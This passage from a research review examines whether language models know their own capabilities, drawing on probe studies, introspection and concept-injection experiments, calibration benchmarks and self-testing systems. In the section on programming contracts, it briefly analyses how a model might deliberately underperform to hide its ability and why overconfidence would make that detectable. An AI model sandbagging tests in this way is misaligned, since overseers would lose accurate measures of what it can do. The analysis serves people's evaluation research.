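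The probes ranked the problems by human difficulty accurately, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). They were less accurate at ranking them by the model's own success rate, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.64. Data quality may explain part of this gap. The human ratings are based on large numbers of students, while the success rates are based on 50 attempts per problem for the smaller models and only five for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

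Comparing predictions gives better evidence that difficulty for the model differs from difficulty for people. The probe was better than human difficulty ratings at predicting which problems GPT-OSS-20B would fail, at every level of reasoning effort. As effort increased, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the human ratings fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. The model wrote longer reasoning on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. A system that judged its competence by how hard a task is for people would therefore misjudge some of its own abilities.

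More reasoning also made success harder to predict. On a mixture of maths tests, GPT-OSS-20B improved from 86.6% to 92.0% as its reasoning effort rose from low to high, while the AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear probe reached 0.76, so some of the information was still there in a form that the linear probe did not capture, but the non-linear probe was worse at predicting exact success rates. If the pattern holds for stronger models, the signal available before an answer may be weakest in the systems most likely to have general capability, because more of their success depends on reasoning they have not yet done.

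The models' information about what students find hard only ranks competition problems by difficulty. It does not show how well a competent professional would do, even in mathematics, so it does not provide the human standard needed to judge general capability.

### Whether the model uses the information

Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each problem to the model with the best balance of expected success and cost. On one maths benchmark, this routing matched the strongest model's 92% at about 70% lower cost. But the routing software made those choices, so the result does not show that the models themselves use the information.

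There is some evidence that models use signals of this kind. In the trivia experiments, some models occasionally replied that they did not know, although the prompt told them to answer. Those questions had even lower probe scores than the ones the models attempted and got wrong. The models may decline when the signal is low, but an unfamiliar name could cause both the low score and the reply. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the behaviour changes. Ferrando and colleagues, cited by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, did this in small Gemma models. They found directions representing whether the model can recall facts about a particular person or thing, and changing them affected whether it refused to answer.

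Christopher Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) tested metacognition in language models with two games adapted from animal research. Animals cannot say how confident they are, so psychologists offer them choices that bring a reward only if the animal can tell what it knows.

In the Delegate Game, the model earns points for a team and can either answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate. Ackerman measures separately which questions the model can answer. Suppose it can answer 50 out of 100, and the teammate gets half of any set of questions right. If the model delegates at random, the team can expect 50 points. If it delegates exactly the 50 questions it would get wrong, the team can expect 75. The model gains only by choosing the right questions to pass on, so a general statement of confidence does not help. A model could also do fairly well by delegating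 questions that look hard to anyone, so the analysis has to account for visible signs of difficulty.

In the Second Chance Game, the model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and must choose again without seeing that answer. To avoid repeating the mistake, it must work out what it would have said the first time and choose something else. The game therefore tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer, while the Delegate Game tests whether it can judge its chance of being right.

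Ackerman found evidence of both abilities in leading models released since early 2024, and it tended to be stronger in newer ones. The models' output probabilities also suggested that they have an internal signal that could guide these choices. But the abilities were coarse and depended on the context, and they differed considerably between similarly capable models. The games show that some models act on information about individual questions, but not that they assess their overall ability.

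Even if a model uses an internal signal, it may have little control over it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* tested control with a method from neuroscience, in which people try to raise a score that secretly depends on their brain activity. The model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to increase a score from a probe, which read a property such as positive sentiment from the model's activations. The model did not know what the probe measured. Because the sentence never changed, the model could raise the score only by changing its internal state. Across four models, some settings produced statistically significant effects, but they were small and inconsistent. The experiment did not involve confidence, but it makes it less likely that similar models could deliberately hide or inflate a competence signal.

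### Comparing the model with an outside observer

A model could use information about itself and still have no advantage over an outsider. The standard test of privileged access extends the temperature comparison to other behaviour. Researchers give two models the same evidence about one of them, the target, and see which predicts the target's behaviour better. They should also repeat the test with the other model as the target, since the first target might simply be the better predictor. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* also requires self-access to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

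Earlier research did not always make this comparison. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues asked models how likely their answers were to be correct, and also trained predictors to estimate in advance whether a model would answer correctly. The results showed that models contain information about their own correctness, but did not show that other models lack it. Binder and colleagues made the comparison in 2024 and found an advantage for self-prediction. According to Ashuach and colleagues, that advantage was often limited to simple settings and did not carry over consistently to new kinds of task.

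Since then, the clearest positive result has come from explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. A second model, the predictor, saw one patient and the first model's answer, and then had to guess its answer for a patient who differed in one or two details. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

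gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across the 18 models, gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

They then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced larger gains in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This held even when the outside model was stronger. Access to their private reasoning text might have helped some models, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not produce any, still had a 1.7-point advantage.

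However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong guess. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

Other experiments found that models had no advantage in predicting their own success. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama would answer questions correctly in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Without seeing the answers, Llama was right about itself 77.6% of the time, and Qwen was right about Llama 78.2% of the time. These figures are weak evidence on their own, because Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly. A rule that always predicted success would score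 about the same, so a real advantage could go unnoticed. But Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen judged both models' correctness more accurately than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the right answers.

Xiao and colleagues also trained a single, much smaller model on marked answers from eight models. On average, it predicted whether those models' answers were correct better than eight separately trained predictors did, with accuracy 2.2 percentage points higher and AUROC 0.041 higher. It also worked for models it had not seen in training, but it transferred less well to new kinds of question. A long record of marked answers from many models was therefore more useful for predicting a model's correctness than being that model.

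*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions about behaviour instead of correctness. An automated investigator looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, then edited the prompt until it found what affected that behaviour. In one case, a Gemma model misread what a short piece of code would do in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed two misleading variables, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The researchers turned thousands of these experiments into questions about whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour.

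After training on questions about their own behaviour, models became much better at predicting it, including in situations unlike those in the training data. To test whether models have privileged access to facts about themselves, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on questions about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own. Training had taught the models useful facts about how a particular model behaves, but any similar model could learn those facts from the same data.

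### Why the results differ

One reason is that the outside models had different amounts of evidence. In the explanation experiment, the outside model saw a single answer and had to infer the reasons for it. In Xiao and Karvonen's experiments, the outside model trained on many examples of the target's past behaviour, which would show, for instance, that the target tends to give too much weight to a patient's age. Mayne and colleagues' result therefore shows that a model's explanations contain information that another model cannot get from one answer. The other model might still be able to learn the same thing from a thousand answers.

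A model's explanation of its answer can also be informative even if the model doesn't inspect its internal state. The same parameters produce both the answer and the explanation, so a model that gives a lot of weight to age when making a diagnosis is also likely to mention age when asked for its reasons. This would still give the model an advantage over an outside observer in explaining its answers, but it is closer to having consistent habits of thought than to introspection.

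What a model is asked to predict also matters. The temperature experiment tested models on a setting that the surrounding software applies to the network's output after the network has finished computing it, so the model may have no direct internal record of the setting. Self-reports and predictions by other models were both no better than chance, so the failure is weak evidence about whether models can access information that is in their activations.

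Ashuach and colleagues made the most direct attempt to reconcile the results. They trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer correctly, using either the target's activations or those of another model reading the same question. On the full set of questions, the target's own activations gave no reliable advantage. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so evidence that the other model would succeed was usually good evidence that the target would too.

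Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the target's own activations now gave better predictions than another model's in all nine combinations of model and dataset, closing about 5% of the remaining gap to perfect discrimination. The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which fits the idea that it comes from the model's attempt to retrieve a fact from memory. In mathematics, the target's activations gave no advantage at any layer. These results would make sense if each model has memorised a somewhat different set of facts, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends mainly on the problem itself and so can be predicted from any competent model's activations.

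Selecting only the disagreements also makes the test harder for the outsider. If the outsider's activations partly reflect its own chance of success, that information is misleading here, because the outsider fails wherever the other model succeeds. The result is good evidence that each model has some information specific to itself, but it exaggerates how much that information would help on an ordinary mix of questions.

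These results strengthen the case that a developer's records can be more useful than a system's private information for predicting what the system will get right. The private information seems to help a little in predicting which facts the system knows, and hardly at all in predicting whether it can solve a maths problem. A developer with marked answers from many models can train an outside predictor that does about as well as the system itself. However, the largest models in these comparisons of correctness had around 70 billion parameters, and nobody has reported the same test on the most capable current systems.

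### Changing an internal state and asking about it

Researchers can also test introspection by adding the pattern for a specific concept to a model's activations and asking whether the model notices. Lindsey did this with Anthropic's Claude models. He found the pattern for a concept such as "bread" by comparing the model's activations for that word with its activations for other words. He then added the pattern while the model was working on an unrelated prompt and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

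Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. With the most effective layer and strength of injection, they detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. They almost never reported an injection when Lindsey had injected nothing. The models missed injections that were too weak and gave confused answers when the injection was too strong. A correct answer is hard to explain as a guess, because nothing in the prompt indicated the concept. Sometimes the model reported an injected thought before it had written anything related to the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text.

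In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word into the model's reply and then asked whether the word was intentional. The model usually described it as an accident. If Lindsey also injected the matching concept into the model's activations before the point where the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for it. This suggests the model was comparing the word with a record of its earlier internal state, rather than only judging whether the word fitted the text.

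These experiments provide the causal evidence that most probe studies lack, but for a narrow and unreliable ability, and they concern injected concepts rather than the model's chance of success. Ashuach and colleagues propose pushing a model's activations along the direction that predicts a right answer to see whether its answers improve. Researchers could try the same intervention in the Delegate Game. If reducing the signal made a model delegate more questions while its actual success rate stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that the model relies on the signal to judge what it can do.

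## How well models predict their own success

A signal inside a model can help it recognise its own capability only if the signal affects the judgements the model acts on. Researchers can examine those judgements by studying the model's predictions of its own success.

### From single questions to whole tasks

The best-known early work is Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which studied models with up to 52 billion parameters and separated two kinds of self-assessment. P(True) is the probability a model gives that an answer it has already proposed is correct. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability it gives, from the question alone, that it will answer correctly. The true value of P(IK) is the share of correct answers when the model answers the same question many times with some randomness.

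Kadavath and colleagues found that the largest models they tested were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, though changing one option to "none of the above" made them worse. To estimate P(IK), the probability that a model knows the answer to a question, they added a small output component to the model and trained it on trivia questions. The model could partly distinguish the arithmetic, programming and story-completion questions it could answer from those it couldn't, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new tasks. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant source or a useful hint, both of which make success more likely. In a comparison of two models with different training data, each was slightly better at predicting its own success than the other's.

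Answering a trivia question takes one step, whereas fixing a fault in a large program can take dozens, and an agent (a model that works through a task with tools) may go wrong and recover along the way. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, extended the idea to whole tasks with P(IS), "I succeed":

P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t | information I)

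The information, I, might be only the task description, or it might include half-finished work or a complete solution. P(IS) can therefore change during a task, and a system that knew its own abilities should make better forecasts as it learns more.

### Forecasts before the work starts

Barkan and colleagues began with 1,140 short Python tasks. They showed a model each task, told it not to solve the task, and asked for the percentage chance that it could do so in one attempt. The prompt warned that a wrong prediction could lead to a very costly mistake. In a separate run, the model attempted the task. They switched reasoning off for models that can reason privately before replying, because such a model could otherwise have solved the task before predicting the result.

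All the models were overconfident and most discriminated better than chance, but neither measure improved consistently as Llama and GPT models became more capable. In the Claude series, overconfidence fell with each step up in general capability, and discrimination seemed to be improving too, but most Claude models still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models.

Self-knowledge grew with ability in only one of the three model families, and the evidence for that family comes from only one kind of programming task. If self-knowledge always grew with ability, a system that reached general capability would probably know its own limits well by then.

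### Nine contracts

Barkan and colleagues next tied forecasts to gains and losses. They offered a model nine programming contracts, one after another, and it could accept or decline each. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. The model saw the results of its earlier contracts and had instructions to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the models in the original group had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They used every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks across nine contracts, which makes 2⁹ = 512 sequences. Exactly half of the contracts were therefore solvable. A model that accepted everything would make nothing on average, and so would one that declined everything. A model with perfect self-knowledge would make an average of 50 cents per contract. (GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5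 came out later, so the researchers adjusted the tasks for them.)

At the ninth contract, every model still predicted a success rate above 50%. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth contract and made more money, even though it got no better at telling which contracts it would succeed on. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned much more with experience.

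Profit can rise without better discrimination because a model that accepts every contract isn't using the discrimination it has. Suppose a model is offered 100 contracts, can complete 50 of them, and gains $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. If it accepts them all, it makes nothing. If it accepts only the 50 with its highest forecasts, it might complete 32 and fail 18, for a profit of $14. Its forecasts rank the contracts equally well in both cases. The successful models mostly learned from experience to be more selective, rather than to predict better which tasks they could do.

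Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions followed from their forecasts. Each model mostly accepted a contract when its forecast was above some threshold and declined it otherwise. At the threshold, accepting and declining should be equally attractive:

p(w) · u(w + 1) + (1 − p(w)) · u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here w is the model's profit so far in dollars, p(w) is its threshold at that profit, and u(w) is the value it places on that profit. Someone who cared only about average profit would have a threshold of 50%. Suppose a model's threshold is 70% at zero profit. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) = −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3, so the model gives losing a dollar more than twice the weight of winning one.

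By this measure all the models were risk-averse, and their choices were approximately rational given their forecasts. Because the stated forecasts predicted what the models did, they suggest that the models had a judgement that guided their actions, which recognition requires. That judgement was not well founded, though, because the forecasts were too high. If a model forecasts a 75% chance of success on a contract but its real chance is 40%, the forecast implies an average gain of 50 cents, while the actual average is a loss of 20 cents.

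Overconfidence would also make it harder for a system to hide its ability. To score exactly 40% on a test, a model has to predict which questions it can get right, choose enough of them to make up 40% of the test, and deliberately fail the rest. An overconfident model would get some of its chosen questions wrong, so its score would fall below the target. Barkan and colleagues think the shortfall would be large enough to detect in the models they tested.

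### Forecasts during and after the work

For longer jobs, Barkan and colleagues used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that ask an agent to fix faults in real software projects. A technical problem prevented them from running one of the tasks. Ten models could each make up to 70 tool calls (such as running a command) per task, and after every call they estimated their chance of eventual success. Some of the models could reason privately this time, because even a reasoning model cannot finish such a task before it starts using tools.

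The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked through a task, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as models learned more about it. These models at first got better at telling tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, then became worse at it than when they started, because their confidence rose quickly on the former but kept climbing slowly on the latter. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models made this distinction between tasks significantly better after finishing than after their first tool call. Reasoning models did no better than the others and sometimes did worse.

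Kaddour and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on a harder set of 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One agent did the work while a second agent, built on the same model, estimated the first agent's chance of success. The second agent could read the project's files but not run code. The table shows the average forecasts at each stage.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
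|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The forecasts fell during the work by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop is not good evidence of growing self-knowledge. Claude's forecasts dropped by an average of 46 points on successes and 38 on failures. By three quarters of the way through, Claude was underestimating its success rate, but its AUROC was only 0.52, so it had become more pessimistic without getting better at telling which attempts were going wrong.

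The opposite trends in the two experiments may come from differences in design. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the agent doing the work judged its own progress. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, another agent reviewed unfinished work, and its prompt asked about signs of confusion. The models and tasks also differed.

Seeing the finished work did not clearly help either. AUROC was slightly lower after the work than before it for all three models, falling from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude. On a task to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success before the work because the setting's exact internal names would be hard to know. After seeing a plausible patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a sensible-looking solution distracts the model from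 what made the task difficult.

With only 100 tasks, however, these differences are uncertain. For Claude, the 95% confidence interval for AUROC ran from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. The experiment is good evidence of overconfidence, because gaps of 34 points or more are far too large to be due to chance. But it does not establish that forecasts made before the work are better than those made after it, and some of these models may distinguish their successes from their failures no better than chance.

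### Asking the model to look for bugs

Telling the agent to find faults in a finished patch before estimating its chance of success reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. In one case, a patch that added a missing identifier to a library catalogue's search failed. The agent without this instruction had given it an 85% chance of success, while the agent told to look for faults gave it 25% after finding that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out of the results.

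Lowering an overconfident model's forecasts always makes them look better calibrated, so Kaddour and colleagues checked whether the bug hunt lowered forecasts more for bad patches than for good ones. For GPT, it lowered both by about the same amount. A simple statistical correction to the ordinary forecasts, fitted to the real outcomes, gave much better calibration than the bug hunt. For Gemini and Claude, forecasts fell more for bad patches than for good ones (18 points against 5 for Gemini, and 16 against 8 for Claude). This suggests that the agent had found real problems, but neither difference was statistically significant.

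Favouring their own work does not fully explain the models' overconfidence. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini each overestimated the success of both their own patches and the other's. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before attempting a task on whether it would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A system that asked other models to confirm its view of itself could therefore get agreement but no useful evidence.

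### Are people any better?

People overestimate themselves too, so overconfidence alone doesn't distinguish models from humans. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes experiments in which Trent Cash and colleagues compared people with four chatbots on tasks that included trivia, predicting American football results and identifying hand-drawn pictures. Both groups tended to be overconfident beforehand. Afterwards, people usually lowered their estimates. Cash gives the example of someone who expects 18 correct answers, gets 15 and then estimates that they got 16. The chatbots did not adjust in this way, and some became more confident.

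The most extreme case was Gemini's attempt to identify 20 drawings. It predicted that it would get about 10 right, got fewer than one right on average, and then estimated that it had got more than 14 right. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5, about as many as the human participants. These models are old, since Cash and colleagues collected the data over two years and published it in 2025, and Gemini's result is weak evidence of how well current systems can read drawings. The experiments show that a system can fail nearly every item in a category without lowering its estimate of its own performance.

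Models compare better with people at telling which individual questions they will get right. According to Barkan and colleagues, the same research found that this ability, called discrimination, was generally similar to people's or better. They had no human comparison for their own programming tasks, which would have taken people much longer than trivia. They also point out that a small minority of people are very well calibrated, so the average person may be too easy a standard for judging whether a system knows its own abilities.

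*ConfidenceBench* (2026) is a more recent comparison that uses expected calibration error. This measure groups forecasts into bands and averages the gap between the mean forecast and the actual success rate in each band, counting gaps in either direction as error. A human tester had the smallest error. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were within about seven points of perfect calibration, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was off by 34.

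Claude Opus 4.5 had a calibration error of 14 points on *ConfidenceBench* and 37 points in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, when it reviewed finished software patches. The two tests differ in many ways, but good calibration on one kind of task evidently doesn't guarantee it on another. A system judging its own ability across most kinds of intellectual work would need to be well calibrated on all of them.

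### A model that answered "no answer"

An experimental OpenAI model gave a more encouraging sign in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better at knowing*, a Stanford mathematics professor had been sending the same unsolved problem to OpenAI's Noam Brown with each new reasoning model, and each model had returned a wrong solution. The experimental model, which OpenAI also tested on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, couldn't solve it either, but recognised that it couldn't. The article also reports that the model gave "no answer" for the hardest Olympiad problem.

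Declining to answer is better than inventing a proof, especially when a human expert would have to spend hours finding the mistake. But this is an anecdote from a company employee, not a measurement. To judge how reliable the model's "no answer" was, we would need to know how often it also gave up on problems it could have solved, and how often it still confidently produced a wrong proof. The model also judged its attempt after trying the problem, which is easier than predicting failure beforehand.

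### Newer models

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) later put a similar question to a much stronger model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. They asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. The model gave each one a probability of success, then spent almost three weeks working through the list. The researchers removed 13 that were already solved, badly stated or answerable only through a loophole in the wording.

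For the remaining 87 open conjectures, the model's average forecast of success was 61.7%, which would mean about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3%, though some of the computer-checked proofs assume geometric facts that the checking software cannot yet express. The forecasts were too high to be useful as probabilities, but they were useful for ranking the conjectures by how likely the model was to solve them (AUROC 0.714). The model solved three of the eight that it rated at 80–89%, but only two of the 42 that it rated at 50–59%.

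Part of the 51-point gap comes from how the model chose the problems. Suppose its estimates were right on average across all open conjectures, but too high for some and too low for others. A list of only the conjectures with high estimates would contain more of the overestimates than of the underestimates, so the model would look overconfident on that list. The experiment can't show how much of the gap this explains, because it has no forecasts below 50%. The experiment is still a realistic test of a system that picks its own work, because such a system would select problems in the same way.

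Other recent measurements also mostly find overconfidence, and suggest that it grows when tasks become harder:

- *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chances on tasks in a computer's command line before taking any action. GLM-5.2, the least overconfident, overestimated its success by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, overestimated by 38 and 41. All the models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but not by enough.
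- *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared twelve models' self-assessments with their accuracy. On standard tasks, Claude's confidence was 2.5 points too low, while every other model's was too high. On hard tasks, all twelve overrated their own ability, by between 17 points for Claude and 60 for a small Qwen model.
- *Last Step Matters* (2026) collected confidence estimates during long web searches. Early estimates were weak predictors of failure. By the last step, average confidence had fallen to 65%, but the calibration error was still 34 points.

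*LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result. On competition mathematics, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b predicted its failures with an AUROC of 0.859 before answering and 0.885 after. Its calibration error after answering was under nine points. The model solves about 57% of the problems at the first attempt, so the test included plenty of both successes and failures. However, for the predictions made after answering, the model was also given information about each problem, including a difficulty rating. Some of the accuracy of those predictions may therefore come from the rating rather than from self-knowledge.

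Yang and colleagues then used the forecasts made before answering to decide when the model should correct its own work. With this method, the model solved 78.0% of the test problems, using an average of 45,000 tokens (pieces of text). When it corrected every answer, it solved 78.5% and used 47,600. The forecasts were accurate by the standards of this research, but acting on them reduced token use by only about 5%.

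Models are not always overconfident, however. In *Beyond Confidence*, Claude was slightly underconfident on the standard tasks, which fits the trend that Barkan and colleagues saw in the Claude series. This is a reason to doubt that overconfidence is permanent, although Claude still overrated its ability on the hard tasks.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) studied whether agents know how long their work will take. One of its preliminary results shows how a model can appear to know itself when it doesn't. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to predict about an hour and a half, largely regardless of how long the task actually took. Claude's runs happened to average 85 minutes, so its predictions looked good. GPT-5.5's averaged 17.5 minutes, so similar predictions were about four times too long. A model that gives much the same chance of success for every task could also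 look accurate only because that figure happens to be close to its average success rate.

These newer results make some of the older ones out of date. The exact gaps that Barkan and Kaddour and their colleagues measured are for models from 2025 or earlier and may not apply to current systems. Barkan and colleagues' finding that more capable models are not generally better at self-prediction also needs retesting. *AgentTime* includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but it measures how well they predict and control their working time, not how well they predict success.

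*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes that an agent's confidence at each step of a long task should match the chance that the whole task succeeds, rather than the chance that the current step is correct. A long task often has several valid solutions, so there may be no single right step. Checking these forecasts requires tasks with known outcomes, so it is hardest for work whose results are difficult to assess.

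### Judging a kind of work as a whole

To conclude that its ability is general, a system has to judge how well it does whole kinds of work, not only single tasks. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 31 datasets on subjects such as health, banking and transport. A typical task was to estimate from a patient's details whether they had diabetes. The researchers described each task to a model and asked it to rate how well it would do.

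For the three weaker models, the ratings were almost unrelated to performance. GPT-4o's ratings were somewhat informative, but the spread of its risk estimates across cases was a better guide, accounting for about 60% of the differences in its performance between datasets. A model that gives almost everyone the same risk has probably not found anything useful in the data. The researchers could calculate this spread without knowing the right answers or asking the model about itself. All four models are now old, and nobody has shown whether current ones are still this poor at predicting their performance on a whole kind of task.

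### Why being first would not show that a system knew

Suppose a system counts as generally capable when it succeeds at 80% of a broad set of professional tasks. If it overestimates its success rate by 40 points, it will report that it has reached this standard when it actually succeeds at 40%. If its developer needs another year to raise the actual rate to 80%, the claim will be false for that year. When the claim becomes true, the system will be ahead of any human who waits for test results, but only because it was already making the claim before it was true.

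A system's claim to have general capability has to be checked for false alarms, as Howe's alarm for induction does. One true claim, however early, is not enough evidence that the system recognised its own capability. We would also need to see that earlier versions, or similar systems without that capability, did not make the same claim.

In many of these experiments, models usefully ranked tasks by how likely they were to complete them. But even a perfect ranking would not show a system's general capability, which depends on how many tasks it can complete and how well. Khaitan and colleagues' model ranked the tasks it was more likely to solve nearer the top, but it predicted six times as many solutions as it found.

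A claim of general capability would be more believable from a system that underrates itself, because such a system would tend to make the claim late. *Beyond Confidence* found that Claude slightly underrated itself on the standard tasks. But low estimates can be as uninformative as high ones, and Claude Opus 4.5's low estimates three quarters of the way through its software tasks are an example. The claim would deserve serious attention if the system had accurately forecast its own results across many unfamiliar kinds of work, including kinds at which it failed. No published experiment has found a system with such a record.

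## Systems that set and mark their own tests

A system with no record of its results in unfamiliar kinds of work could build one by testing itself. It would repeatedly propose a task, attempt it, mark the attempt and use the result to choose the next task. No step needs a person, but how useful the results are depends on which tasks the system chose, how strictly it marked them and how many it tried.

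### A model that examined itself for 5,000 rounds

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune automated this loop. In their method, ACD, a "scientist" model sets tasks for a "subject" model, and one model can play both parts. Each round has four steps:

1. The scientist looks at a random sample of earlier tasks from an archive. At the start, the archive holds only trivial tasks, such as repeating "Hello, world!".
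2. It writes a new family of tasks as a short program, with instructions for the subject and a way to mark the answers. It also checks how easily the subject solves a draft and adjusts the difficulty.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if it is not "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the task several times. The archive records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

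If a task has a single right answer, the program checks it directly. Otherwise GPT-4o acts as the judge.

With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks, at about 10 cents per task. The tasks fell into 25 groups, including legal interpretation, poetry and mathematical proof. About a fifth of the proposals were still new at the end. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues, but it failed to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and change "dog" to "cat".

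Lu and colleagues paid survey workers with chatbot experience to check the tasks and the automatic marking, allowing up to two minutes per task. The workers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Agreement between their marks and the automatic judge's had an F1 score of 0.86, which combines the share of answers passed by the judge that people also passed with the share of answers passed by people that the judge also passed. The judge was slightly lenient, and agreement was lower on very difficult tasks, though two minutes may have been too short for people to mark those accurately.

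An F1 of 0.86 is weaker evidence of a reliable judge than it looks, because the score depends on the share of answers that are right. If human graders passed 75% of the answers, a judge that passed every answer would score 0.86.

Some of the published answers also don't match their tasks. In one listed success, the task requires a sentence in Lojban, an invented language, but the answer is in Ithkuil, a different one. In one listed failure, the task requires a cipher made of colour words, but the answer uses animals. Each family contains several versions of a task, so these answers may belong to different versions from the ones printed with them. If so, the mistake is in the presentation rather than the marking, but a system that relied on such an archive would still need someone to find the mistake.

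### How the choice of tasks shapes the result

By its own marking, GPT-4o succeeded on 87.6% of the ACD tasks, with rates ranging from 97.8% in scientific reasoning to 56.1% in advanced mathematics. These figures don't measure its success rate at intellectual work in general, because the model that set the tasks also adjusted their difficulty to the model being tested. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 set the tasks for GPT-4o instead, it produced 2,873 new ones in 46 groups, many of them more abstract and interdisciplinary. GPT-4o was tested in both runs, so the difference in tasks came from changing the model that set them.

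Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, developed a more systematic way to choose what to test. Their method, ACE, first had OpenAI's o4-mini divide mathematics into ten areas and 78 skills, for which it wrote 8,529 tasks. ACE then places the skills on a map, with similar ones close together. From the scores so far, it estimates the subject's score on every untested skill and how uncertain each estimate is. The simplest rule is to test the most uncertain skill next:

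next skill = argmax V[f(x)]

Here f(x) is the subject's score on skill x, and V is the variance, a measure of uncertainty. A second rule chooses the skill whose result should most reduce the average uncertainty about the other skills. With o3-mini as the subject, both rules reduced prediction error by similar amounts, but the second reduced uncertainty faster.

This could save a system a lot of testing, but it assumes that similar skills have similar scores. GPT-4o's success with 17 clues and failure with a three-step edit suggest that a model's abilities can be more uneven than that. If a weak skill lies between two strong ones, ACE may give it a high score without testing it. The map also leaves out any skill that o4-mini did not list.

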